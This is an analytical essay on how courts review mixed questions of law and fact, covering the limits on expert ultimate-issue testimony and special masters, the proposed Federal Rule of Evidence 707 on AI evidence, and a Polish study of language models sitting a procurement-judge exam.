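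Sangiuliano and Friedman (2025) argue in *What is the Standard of Review for (Mixed) Constitutional Questions?* that the decision conflicts with *Housen*. Under *Housen*, appeal courts defer to a trial judge on mixed questions, even in a constitutional challenge to a statute. If the casino managers had started in an ordinary court and won, an appeal court would therefore have had to defer on whether the interference was substantial. Because they started in a tribunal, it did not have to. Some provincial appeal courts have concluded that the 2024 decision implicitly overruled *Housen* on this point. The alternative is to disregard the Supreme Court's 2024 statements about mixed questions, on the ground that the Court overlooked its own earlier rule. Sangiuliano and Friedman see advantages and disadvantages in both approaches and do not choose between them.

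## Who decides whether the facts meet the standard

Suppose a data recorder shows that a mail van was going 38 mph, and a dashcam shows the rain, the light and the distance at which a cyclist came into view. Both sides accept this evidence and agree that drivers owe other people reasonable care. The trial judge rules that the driver was careless. On appeal, three judges think the driving was careful enough, though they can see why someone might disagree. They accept the trial judge's findings of fact, to which they would have to defer, and the judge's statement of the law, which they could correct if it were wrong. They disagree only about whether the driving, on those facts, met the standard of reasonable care.

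This is a mixed question of law and fact in its purest form. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, Newman finds the phrase in more than 10,000 court opinions and quotes one court that called such questions "elusive abominations." Stating the rule more clearly would not help the judges agree unless the rule became detailed enough to cover this very drive.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in an 1881 book that a judge could prepare a series of hypothetical instructions, one for each set of facts the jurors might find. The torts professor Francis Bohlen pointed out in 1924 that nobody can foresee every combination of facts. Judges therefore explain the rule in general terms and let the jurors apply it. In American criminal trials, the Constitution requires judges to let jurors do this for every element of the crime. So at trial the fact-finder usually answers the mixed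 question too. Courts have had more trouble deciding how far an appeal court must accept that answer.

### Four approaches on appeal

Newman identifies four approaches in the case law. The last column shows what each would mean for the appeal judges who mildly disagree about the van.

| Approach | What the appeal court does | Result for the van |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | Decides afresh whether the facts meet the standard | Reverse |
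| Clear error | Treats the whole ruling like a finding of fact | Uphold |
| Separate parts | Defers on the facts but not on the law | Unclear, because neither part is in dispute |
| Predominance | Asks whether the question is mainly legal or mainly factual, then uses the matching standard | Uphold, because federal courts usually defer on carelessness |

Separating the factual and legal parts works only when the dispute is about one of them. If the trial judge had misread the data recorder, or had thought that drivers owe cyclists no care, the appeal court could deal with the mistake under the appropriate standard. But the disagreement about whether 38 mph was careless remains after the court has dealt with both parts. When constitutional rights are involved, some courts also examine the facts afresh, as the Supreme Court did with the loudspeaker review in *Bose*.

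The first two approaches settle the van's case, but each treats all mixed questions alike. If appeal courts always decided afresh, they would have to reconsider every judge's ruling on negligence. If they always deferred, the limits on police searches could depend on which trial judge heard the case. The Supreme Court has used each approach at different times, and admitted in 1982 that its decisions had not been consistent.

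### Legal work or factual work

The Court made that admission in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint*, a dispute over whether a railcar manufacturer's seniority system discriminated against Black workers. It also defined mixed questions the way federal courts still do. But it treated the employer's intent as a pure question of fact, so it did not have to decide how appeals courts should review mixed questions.

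Two years later the Ninth Circuit proposed a way to sort mixed questions. In *United States v. McConney* (1984), it had to decide how closely to review a ruling that an emergency excused the police from the usual limits on a search. Judge William Norris reasoned that some mixed questions call mainly for experience with "the mainsprings of human conduct," and that appeal courts should defer to the trial judge on those. Others require judgment about the values behind a legal principle, and appeal courts should answer those themselves. Norris put the question of whether an emergency excused the police in the second group.

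Deciding whether someone was careless takes both experience of human conduct and a judgment about values. Someone who has driven in the rain for years has a sense of how fast sensible people go, but how much danger a driver may impose on a cyclist to deliver the mail on time depends on values. Federal appeal courts generally defer to trial judges on negligence, though Norris's contrast between experience and values doesn't obviously require them to.

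The Supreme Court adopted the predominance approach in *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018). Lakeridge, a bankrupt company, owed U.S. Bank more than $10 million and owed its parent company, MBP, $2.76 million. Lakeridge asked a court to approve a plan that would reduce what both creditors could recover. The bank refused to consent, so Lakeridge needed the consent of another creditor, and the law does not count the consent of an "insider" such as a parent company. Kathleen Bartlett, a member of MBP's board, then sold MBP's claim for $5,000 to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon she was dating, and he consented to the plan.

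The bankruptcy judge ruled that Rabkin was not an insider. Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, divided that ruling into three steps:

- The judge chose a legal test. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, Rabkin could be an insider only if he had bought the claim at less than arm's length. Appeal courts decide without deference whether such a test is right.
- The judge found the basic facts, for example that the couple lived apart, kept separate finances, and that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment. Appeal courts review these findings for clear error.
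- The judge decided that, on those facts, the sale was at arm's length. This was the mixed question.

Kagan wrote that the standard of review for the third step depends on whether answering the question "entails primarily legal or factual work." An appeal court should normally decide the question afresh if answering it means developing further principles that will be useful in other cases, and should normally defer if it means weighing evidence, judging credibility and sifting details peculiar to one case. An arm's-length sale is one made as though the two sides were strangers, and Kagan thought the question of whether this sale qualified was about as factual as a mixed question can be.

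Kagan also observed that courts had never tried to elaborate on the idea of a deal between strangers, so a fresh decision on appeal would give other judges little guidance. The lack of elaboration is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may be partly a result of deference. Courts that defer on a question have few occasions to develop principles for it.

Under *Lakeridge*, appeal courts can correct a judge who misunderstands what "arm's length" means or invents a new test for it, and they can refine the standard if bankruptcy judges start to diverge. But they may not re-decide an ordinary case. Constitutional questions are often an exception. Appeal courts decide afresh whether the police had probable cause for a search, or whether a confession like Frank Miller's was voluntary, even when most of the work is factual.

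Four of the nine justices warned that the outcome depended on the Ninth Circuit's test, which the Court had not agreed to review. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four, suggested that the right test might compare Rabkin with the insiders listed in the statute, who include relatives of a company's officers. That comparison might involve more legal work and so call for de novo review. Rabkin might well have counted as an insider under that test, since Bartlett had offered the claim to nobody else and there was no evidence that anyone had negotiated the price. The wording of a rule can therefore determine who applies it. Similarly, if a state treats speeding as negligence in itself, the question about the van becomes how fast it was going.

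In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court combined the new test with the older method of separating the parts. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's computer code for its Android phones, and a jury found that this was "fair use," which copyright law permits. The Court said that appeal judges should first try to break a mixed question into its factual and legal parts. When a question "can be reduced no further," they should ask whether answering it is mainly legal or factual work. The Court left questions such as how much Google had copied and whether the copying harmed Oracle's market to the jury. It considered the final question of fairness mainly legal, decided it afresh, and reached the same answer as the jury.

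Newman thinks it is not entirely clear what the Court meant by a question that can't be reduced any further. Most questions can be reduced a little more, but this only shrinks the part that mixes law and fact without removing it. "Was the driver careless?" could be split into "Must drivers go below the limit in heavy rain?", which is a question of law, and "Was this rain heavy?", which looks like a question of fact. But two people who agree on how many millimeters fell can still disagree about whether the rain was heavy.

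### Questions of law that still get deference

In immigration cases, the classification can determine whether a court may hear an appeal. For some deportation orders, Congress allows federal courts to consider only "constitutional claims or questions of law." *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020) concerned two men whom the government had ordered deported after drug crimes. More than a decade later, changes in the law made them eligible to ask for relief, but they had missed a 90-day deadline to reopen their cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, the agency's appeals body, refused to extend the deadline because the men had not been diligent enough. A federal appeals court would not review that decision because it considered diligence a question of fact.

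The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. It held that applying a legal standard to undisputed facts counts as a "question of law" under this statute. Otherwise, the Board could badly misapply a rule and escape review by stating the rule correctly. The Court also relied on a long-standing presumption that courts may review what agencies do.

The Court extended this reasoning in *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024) to a question that depended on the details of one family's life. Situ Wilkinson, who came from Trinidad and Tobago, had overstayed a tourist visa. He asked to remain because his removal would harm his seven-year-old son, an American citizen with severe asthma. Before immigration officers detained him, he visited the boy every weekend and contributed $1,200 a month, almost half his wages. The statute required "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship." The immigration judge believed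 every witness but ruled that the hardship was no worse than one would normally expect when a family loses a parent and provider.

Six justices agreed that that ruling raised a question of law, so federal courts could review it, though not the underlying facts, such as how serious the asthma was. Yet the majority opinion also called the question primarily factual and said that courts must therefore review it deferentially. Justice Alito, dissenting with two others, objected that on this reading almost any ruling would raise a question of law, even a trial judge's decision about the length of the court day.

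Newman was surprised by the statement in *Wilkinson* that a mixed question is a question of law however closely it depends on the facts. He thought it cast doubt on the *Lakeridge* test. The Court applied that test again a year later in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). The Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence on a point is in "approximate balance." Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, claimed that his service had caused post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two concluded that he did not have it, and a fourth thought he had it but that other doctors might disagree. The department's appeals board found that the evidence was not in approximate balance, and Bufkin wanted a court to weigh the evidence again.

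Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that courts should review the board's decision only for clear error. He reasoned that comparing the strength of the evidence on each side is mainly factual work, even though "approximate balance" is a legal standard. Probable cause, by contrast, comes from the Constitution and depends on what a hypothetical reasonable officer would conclude. Judges refine that standard over many cases into rules police can follow, whereas a decision about Bufkin's medical reports would be unlikely to guide anyone else.

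Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that courts would need legal rules for "approximate balance" too. Suppose two doctors support a veteran's claim and two oppose it. The evidence may not be balanced if one of the four won a Nobel Prize for discovering the condition and the others have just left medical school. A doctor who examined the veteran may also deserve more weight than one who only read the file. Thomas's reasoning seems right for the Nobel laureate, because few cases will involve one. It is less convincing for the examining doctor, because that comparison must come up constantly.

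The facts were even more settled in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, which the Court decided in March 2026. Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman in El Salvador had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill every member of the family. He moved several times with his wife and child, but after each move men threatened him and demanded money. One of them attacked him when he visited his hometown. The family fled to the United States in 2021 and applied for asylum.

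The immigration judge believed him. But asylum requires past "persecution" or a well-founded fear of future persecution. Under the regional appeals court's precedents, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm." The judge ruled that these threats did not meet that standard, noting that Urias-Orellana had submitted no medical or psychological evaluation. The judge also found no well-founded fear, because Urias-Orellana had often escaped danger by moving, and the danger had returned only when he went back to his hometown or nearby.

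All nine justices held that courts must accept the agency's answer unless the evidence would compel any reasonable person to reach the opposite one. The rule covers both what happened to the applicant and whether it amounts to persecution. Jackson wrote the opinion, although she had dissented in *Bufkin*. She argued mainly from the statute. The Court had reviewed findings on persecution this way in 1992, and Congress adopted very similar wording in 1996. She explained that *Guerrero-Lasprilla* and *Wilkinson* settle whether a court may hear a case, not how much it must defer once it does. This explains *Wilkinson* better than Newman's view that *Bufkin* rejected *Wilkinson*'s language.

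Jackson also argued that deciding whether someone is a refugee mainly requires finding out what happened to them, and that an immigration judge who believes the applicant has still had to assess credibility first. This is a good reason to defer to the finding that Urias-Orellana was truthful, but nobody disputed that finding. The argument is much weaker than the one from the statute because it does little to show that the agency is better than a court at deciding whether a truthful account of death threats describes persecution.

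The family argued only that they met the requirement of significant actual suffering or harm. They might have had a better chance if they had challenged the requirement itself, since even the government agreed that courts decide afresh what the right standard is. Under this division, an AI fact-finder with authority over everything that courts review as mainly factual would decide whether a family has suffered persecution.

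### Whether applying a standard is legal work

Newman objects to the premise of the test used in these cases. He regards applying a standard as a legal task, however many facts a judge has to find along the way. Warner had made a related complaint in 2005. The choice between deference and de novo review matters more than anything else to whether an appeal succeeds, and Warner thought it could not depend on adding up the disputed facts to see whether factual or legal issues predominate.

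*Urias-Orellana* is a good example of what worries Newman. The courts accepted Urias-Orellana's account, so the remaining question was how much terror a person must endure before American law offers protection. Another immigration judge could believe an identical account and find persecution, and a court might consider both answers reasonable. The two immigration judges would then in effect be applying different rules to families who faced identical threats, whereas if two judges disagree about the speed of a van, at least one of them is mistaken about what happened.

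Defenders of the test can answer that which court is better suited to decide matters more than whether the task is called legal or factual. Applying a standard may always be partly legal, but someone still has to decide whether appellate judges would do it better and whether their answer would help in other cases. The Supreme Court relied on both considerations in 1991, when it said that deference makes sense if the trial court is "better positioned" to decide or if close scrutiny on appeal would not make the law clearer.

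The first reason is strong in *Lakeridge*, where the bankruptcy judge had heard Rabkin and Bartlett testify and had to assess their motives. It is weaker when nobody disputes the facts. It was also doubtful in *Bufkin* because, as Jackson pointed out in her dissent, the department's final decision came from a board that itself hears appeals. The court reviewing the board specializes in veterans' claims, so she thought it might be the better judge of whether the evidence was balanced.

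The second reason depends on how often similar facts come up. In *Lakeridge*, Rabkin bought a $2.76 million claim for $5,000 from a company whose director he was dating. Those facts are unlikely to recur, so an appeal ruling on them would help almost nobody. Many asylum seekers report death threats, however, and a ruling on which threats amount to persecution could guide hundreds of immigration judges. The case for deference based on competence is therefore weaker in *Urias-Orellana* than in *Lakeridge*, though Congress may still choose deference for speed or finality.

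Newman suggests, though only tentatively, that courts review decisions more closely where they most want a clear rule. But this idea explains why courts treat police searches and negligence differently better than the number of facts involved does, because judging a search can require as much attention to who did what as judging a collision.

### Trade and trademarks in England

English courts have also used the word "law" to review the answer to a mixed question, but they limit when they can overturn it. In *Edwards v Bairstow* (1955), two men had bought a spinning plant and sold it in parts at a profit. Tax commissioners decided that this was not "an adventure in the nature of trade," so the men did not owe tax on the profit as trading income. The courts could hear an appeal from the commissioners only on a point of law. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a tribunal makes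 an error of law if it reaches a conclusion that no reasonable tribunal, properly understanding the law, could reach on the facts. It overturned the commissioners' decision because the facts they had found could only amount to trade.

An English appeal court applying this rule to the van would uphold the trial judge's ruling. The appeal judges think the driving was careful enough, but they would not overturn the ruling because they also think a reasonable person could disagree with them.

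The UK Supreme Court enforced similar restraint in *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another* (2025). Iconix owns the sportswear brand Umbro, whose double-diamond logo has appeared on football boots in the UK since 1987. It sued Dream Pairs for selling footwear with a logo it considered too similar to its own. Everyone could see both logos, but the trial judge had to decide whether they were similar enough to confuse the public. He found only a very faint similarity and rejected the claim.

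The Court of Appeal overturned that decision. According to *Dream Pairs in dream land*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, the court called the finding irrational because the judge had not properly considered how the logo would look on someone else's feet, seen from above and at an angle. The court then made its own comparison and found a moderately high similarity and a likelihood of confusion.

Bristows' commentary, *Rapid Reaction*, reports that the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Dream Pairs' appeal. D Young & Co explains that the justices found no clear error of law or irrationality in the trial judge's assessment, so the Court of Appeal should not have interfered. Appeal judges can look at a pair of shoes as well as a trial judge can, so finality explains this restraint better than any advantage the trial judge has in seeing the evidence. The rule also gives appeal judges a reason to call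 a finding irrational when they merely disagree with it, since they cannot replace it otherwise. D Young & Co advises brand owners to make their best case the first time.

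## Advisers who may report facts but not decide

Juries, trial judges and agencies make findings that others must accept, at least up to a point. Courts also get help from advisers whose conclusions normally bind nobody. An expert witness gives the fact-finder an opinion based on special knowledge. A special master, often an experienced lawyer or retired judge, hears evidence for a judge and recommends findings. Courts want these advisers to inform decisions without making them, but have had trouble writing rules that achieve this.

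Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. If the cyclist hires an engineer to work out the van's speed from the damage to both vehicles, the cyclist's lawyer must first persuade the judge that four things are probably true: the engineer's knowledge will help the jury, the opinion rests on enough data, the methods are reliable, and the engineer applied them reliably to this collision. The engineer may then tell the jurors that the van was going 38 mph, but they don't have to believe it.

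### The old rule against ultimate issues

By the late nineteenth century, several American states barred witnesses from giving an opinion on an "ultimate issue," meaning a question that the jury had to answer to decide the case. An Illinois court worried in 1873 that jurors would otherwise have nothing to do except record what the witness had found. Witnesses could still testify on closely related points, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). In a malpractice suit, a witness could testify that malpractice might have caused the patient's condition, but not that it had. In a dispute over a will, a witness could describe the dead woman's state of mind but not say whether she had the mental capacity to make one.

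The note to *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue* (2010), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, criticizes the ban and describes the odd phrases witnesses used to get around it. A witness could call the accused insane but could not say that he was unable to tell right from wrong, which was closer to the legal test. Doctors who were sure of a cause had to say "might or could," and the judge might then rule the opinion too weak to support a verdict. Courts ignored the ban when they needed opinions on drunkenness, handwriting, value and speed. A court that applied it strictly would have had to exclude the engineer's figure of 38 mph from a speeding trial. It would also have had to stop a chemist from telling jurors that a powder was cocaine, an example in *§ 24.06 Ultimate Issue Rule*.

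The ban on opinions about the ultimate issue excluded testimony for being too close to the verdict, whatever sort of question it answered. It applied equally to whether a powder is cocaine and whether a driver was careless. Most jurors need help with the first, a question of fact, but can answer the second, a mixed question, about as well as an engineer can. The ban's justification was also weak, because jurors remain free to reject any opinion. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called the complaint that witnesses were usurping the jury's role "empty rhetoric." Courts were abandoning the ban by the 1940s, and Rule 704(a) abolished it in federal courts in 1975, so an opinion there is no longer objectionable just because it addresses an ultimate issue.

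### Opinions that courts still refuse

An opinion must still help the jury, which it doesn't do if it merely tells jurors which side should win. The drafters compared witnesses who give such opinions to the oath-helpers of medieval trials, who swore that they believed one of the parties. Oregon's rule has nearly the same wording as Rule 704(a). In 1985 an Oregon court ruled that an expert should not have given an opinion on whether the defendants were negligent, according to the notes to *Rule 704. Opinion on ultimate issue* in the Oregon Revised Statutes. Under that approach, the engineer could say that the van was going 38 mph and would have stopped in time at 30, but not that the driver was negligent.

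The drafters illustrated the limit with two questions about a man's will. A lawyer may not ask an expert, "Did T have capacity to make a will?" but may ask whether T could understand what he owned and who his natural heirs were, and could form a rational plan for dividing his property. Those are the legal criteria for capacity, so an expert who answers yes to the second question has in effect answered the first.

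Asking an expert about each legal criterion for capacity, rather than about capacity itself, makes the expert use the legal standard. An expert who says "capacity" may have a medical standard in mind, and the jurors would have no way of knowing. The practice therefore has a better justification than the verbal tricks that discredited the old ban, though it resembles them. But unless the jurors doubt the expert, it leaves them no more to decide than a question about capacity itself would.

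Congress restored part of the old ban in 1984, after John Hinckley was tried for shooting President Reagan in 1981. Experts for each side told the jury whether they thought Hinckley had been sane, and the jury surprised many people by finding him not guilty by reason of insanity. Under the resulting Rule 704(b), an expert in a criminal case must not state an opinion about whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defense. Experts may still diagnose an illness and describe its symptoms.

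*Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony*, a commentary in a journal of psychiatry and law, recounts how Senator Arlen Specter challenged this kind of line in an exchange with the psychiatrist Seymour Halleck. They discussed a hypothetical mother who had killed her child. Halleck thought a psychiatrist should report whether she had truly mistaken her victim's identity. Specter suggested that an expert who found that she thought she was killing the devil would "necessarily" find that she did not intend to kill her child. Jurors could draw that conclusion as easily as the expert, so forbidding the expert to state it would change very little.

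### One inference short in *Diaz*

In August 2020 Delilah Diaz drove up to a border crossing from Mexico. An officer who tried to roll down one of her windows heard a crunch inside the door, and a search turned up 54 pounds of methamphetamine, worth about $368,550, in the door panels and under the trunk carpet. Diaz said that the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she knew nothing about the drugs. She had met him two or three times and did not know his phone number or where he lived. The crime required that she "knowingly" carried the drugs, and her knowledge was the only issue seriously in dispute.

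The prosecution called Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had never interviewed Diaz, as an expert on drug traffickers. The trial judge would not let him say that all couriers know what they are carrying, but let him say that most do, and he testified that "in most circumstances, the driver knows." He explained that a trafficking organization using an unknowing driver could not be sure where the drugs would end up, and would have to get them out of the car without anyone noticing. Under cross-examination he agreed that traffickers sometimes use such drivers. The jury convicted Diaz, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison. She later admitted that she had invented the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs before.

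The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that Rule 704(b) covers only opinions about the defendant. An expert in an arson trial who says that all people in the defendant's position set fires maliciously breaks the rule even without naming the defendant, because "all" includes the defendant. But "most couriers" might not include Diaz, so the jurors still had to decide whether she was one of them. Thomas also reasoned that Rule 704(b), as an exception to Rule 704(a), can forbid only some of the opinions on ultimate issues that Rule 704(a) permits. If it forbade everything that concerned the defendant's state of mind, it would be broader than the old ban that Rule 704(a) abolished.

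Justice Gorsuch, dissenting in *Diaz v. United States*, thought that "about" meant "concerning." Everyone agreed that Flood could not have said that Diaz "most likely knew." Gorsuch saw no real difference between that testimony and telling jurors that most people in her position know, then inviting them to conclude that she was like most people. He asked what the Court would do with an expert who said that couriers "almost always" know, or that 99 percent of them do. The Court would have to draw a new line or let the exception lapse.

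He also argued that if the testimony was not about Diaz's mental state, it was irrelevant at her trial. The majority can fairly answer that evidence may bear on a question without stating a conclusion on it. Testimony about the van's speed, for example, is relevant to carelessness but is not an opinion on it.

The argument about 99 percent is harder to answer, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that, without the expert, the jurors would think a driver with hidden drugs is 50 percent likely to know about them. Suppose they also think Diaz's story is four times as likely to come from someone who knew as from someone who didn't. They should then be 80 percent sure that she knew. An expert's figure for couriers in general replaces the 50 percent, so the same story leaves the jurors with a different probability that she knew.

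| Share of couriers who know, according to the expert | Probability that Diaz knew |
|---|---|
| No expert (even bet) | 80% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

Flood's word "most" could fit any of the last three rows. The majority distinguishes only "most" from "all", so it treats those rows alike, even though jurors have less left to decide as the figure rises. Real jurors may not reason this way. In Gary Wells's experiments, people were reluctant to hold a bus company liable merely because it ran most of the buses. Gorsuch feared instead that jurors would give a government agent's testimony too much weight.

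His best practical point was that the expert's generalization can be wrong. Government agents used to testify, often with the courts' permission, that all couriers know what they are carrying. The government stopped making this claim after too much evidence emerged of couriers who did not know. Jurors in the earlier trials had no good way to check the claim, and if they relied on a false premise, leaving the last inference to them would not have protected the defendant.

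Justice Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately that defendants also benefit from the majority's reading. Under it, a psychiatrist may tell jurors that when people with schizophrenia as severe as the defendant's commit violence, they generally do not appreciate that it is wrong. Diaz's own expert, a car mechanic, testified that there was "no way for someone to suspect or know" that the car contained drugs, and Diaz conceded that the dissent's reading would have excluded this testimony too. Taken literally, the mechanic's statement covers every possible driver, including Diaz, so it looks like the kind of opinion Thomas said experts may not give. Jackson described it as testimony that a driver would "almost certainly" not know, which the majority's reading permits. If a single adverb can make the difference, the rule controls the wording of expert testimony more than its effect on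 the jury.

### Special masters and *La Buy*

Unlike an expert, who only gives evidence, a special master can run hearings, question witnesses and write findings, so appointing one delegates some of the judge's own work. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits when a judge may do this. If the parties consent, a master can take on almost any duty. Without consent, a master may conduct a trial and find facts only on issues that a judge would decide without a jury, and only if an "exceptional condition", an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages justifies it. Masters may also handle matters before or after trial that no available judge in the district can handle effectively and in time.

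The Supreme Court read the phrase "exceptional condition" strictly in *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957). Judge Walter La Buy of Chicago had two related antitrust cases. In one, 87 shoe repairers claimed that manufacturers, wholesalers and retail chains had conspired against them. La Buy expected each trial to take about six weeks, and his calendar was full, so he sent both cases to a lawyer who would hear the evidence as master. Both sides objected, and a federal appeals court ordered him to take the cases back.

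The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, calling the arrangement "little less than an abdication of the judicial function." It reasoned that a crowded calendar could not be exceptional, since nearly every court had one. It thought the complexity of the cases was a reason for an experienced judge to try them rather than a temporary substitute. The four dissenters objected mainly that the appeals court had stepped in before the trial had finished.

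The Court did allow that a master might calculate each shoe repairer's losses after the judge had decided whether the defendants were liable. Both tasks involve finding facts, but the Court let the judge delegate only the calculation, not the issues on which the case depended, so it divided the work by importance. In the cyclist's lawsuit against the Postal Service, a judge might ask a master to calculate forty years of lost earnings, but a busy calendar would not justify asking the master whether the driver was careless, or even how fast the van was going.

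At the time, a judge in a case without a jury had to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly erroneous. La Buy would therefore have been bound by most of the master's findings, which helps explain the word "abdication". Since 2003 the judge has had to decide afresh every objection to a master's findings of fact or conclusions of law. The parties may agree, with the judge's approval, that the findings of fact will be reviewed only for clear error or, in some cases, will be final.

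Under fresh review, the judge formally makes the decision but need not hear the witnesses again. A judge who doesn't rehear them has only a transcript to weigh against the master's view that the witness who said 38 mph was believable. Appeal judges also work from a transcript, and they usually defer to whoever heard the witnesses. A judge is even more likely to adopt findings that nobody objects to. If a master recommends findings that the van was speeding in heavy rain and that the driver was looking at a phone, the judge still rules on whether the driver was negligent, but those findings leave little to decide.

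Masters once advised juries too. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Peterson* (1920) that a judge could appoint an auditor to sort through disputed accounts for the sale of coal, and that the jury could receive the auditor's report as evidence. The parties could contest the report, so the jury still made the final decision. Federal Rule 53 later allowed a master's findings to be read to jurors as evidence. Since the rule's 2003 revision, courts can use trial masters in jury cases only if the parties consent.

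### A proposed rule for AI evidence

The rules on experts assume that a person gives the opinion and can answer questions about it. An expert who relies on an AI system must satisfy Rule 702, but the rules are less clear when nobody with expertise testifies. For example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime. Solum (2026) reproduces the abstract of Bellin's forthcoming article, which includes this example, in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*.

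The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if the same statement from a human witness would have counted as expert testimony. Such evidence would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702. An early draft, quoted in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments."

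The public could comment until February 16, 2026. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), thought the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. One such worry was that parties would take the rule as permission to do without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," as Law360 reported in *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right, because the rule would have added a requirement where there may now be none.

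Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, summarized the other objections in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some wanted advance notice of AI evidence, and some wanted requirements for AI separate from those for human experts. A few saw no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said there already was one, especially in criminal cases. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it.

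The committee rewrote the rule in response. The revised text covers "artificial intelligence," which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It repeats the four requirements and adds reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low rate of error. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, though an expert could overcome this by describing the system's training and showing that it seldom makes mistakes. The draft note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, since they cannot see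 the machine cross-examined.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised text for comment yet. It planned to consult technical experts in the fall, and an October symposium was to consider whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group of corporate and defense lawyers. Before the symposium, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

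Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to cover statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and its existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. Furman's committee thought the current rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because its remedy is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

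Both versions of Rule 707 concern whether an AI system is reliable, and neither text limits what the system may conclude. Rule 704(b) restricts "an expert witness," so, read literally, it would not stop a prosecutor from offering, without an expert, a system's conclusion that Diaz knew about the drugs. A judge could still exclude that conclusion as unhelpful or unfairly prejudicial.

Extending Rule 704(b) to AI would not fully solve this. Under *Diaz*, the system could presumably report the percentage of couriers who know what they are carrying. It might then report the percentage among couriers who carry more than 50 pounds, have a second phone they say they cannot unlock, and barely know the car's owner. Each added detail narrows the group to people more like Diaz, until she may be the only person in it. The government conceded in *Diaz* that an expert may not say that a hypothetical person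 matching the defendant's description would have known. The Court did not decide whether an expert could say there is a 97 percent probability that such a person would have known.

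## How AI performs at finding facts and applying law, and what courts allow

An adviser's report helps a court only if the adviser is reliable, and there is more evidence on how well AI systems apply law than on how well they find facts. Most researchers give a model a settled account of the facts and ask for the legal result. A few have tested whether models can find facts, but they used case files or short written summaries. We can learn little from such tests about whether a model could tell which of two witnesses was right about the speed of a van.

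### An exam for procurement judges

One experiment in Poland tested AI on both tasks. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models take the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. They had the same time limits as the human candidates but could also search Polish statutes and past rulings. The team submitted the models' answers uncorrected.

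Before the exam, the team checked how well the models could extract simple facts from case files, such as the date of an appeal, the fee paid, and whether the appellant had a representative. On 101 cases that a researcher had verified by hand, GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 98 percent of the time. That figure slightly overstates its ability because some answers were easy to guess. For example, 4 percent of the appeals were late, so a program that always answered "on time" would have scored 96 percent on that item.

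The written part of the exam gave candidates two hours to draft a judgment from a case file, and they needed 50 out of 100 points to pass. The official examiners marked the models' drafts. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the same drafts using the official criteria and the correct answers.

| Model | Legal provisions (out of 30) | Analysis of facts (out of 30) | Examiners' total (out of 100) | GPT-4o's total (out of 100) |
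|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 5 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 85 |

Every model got zero for its use of legal provisions. The drafts cited articles that did not exist or were irrelevant, and GPT-4.1 made up a legal problem that the case did not raise. The marks for analyzing the facts were nearly as low, although the examiners found that Claude and GPT-4.1 had mostly stated the facts accurately. These two models lost marks for how they used the facts. GPT-4.1, for instance, confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, which is partly a legal mistake. The marks for "facts" and "law" therefore do not measure two separate abilities.

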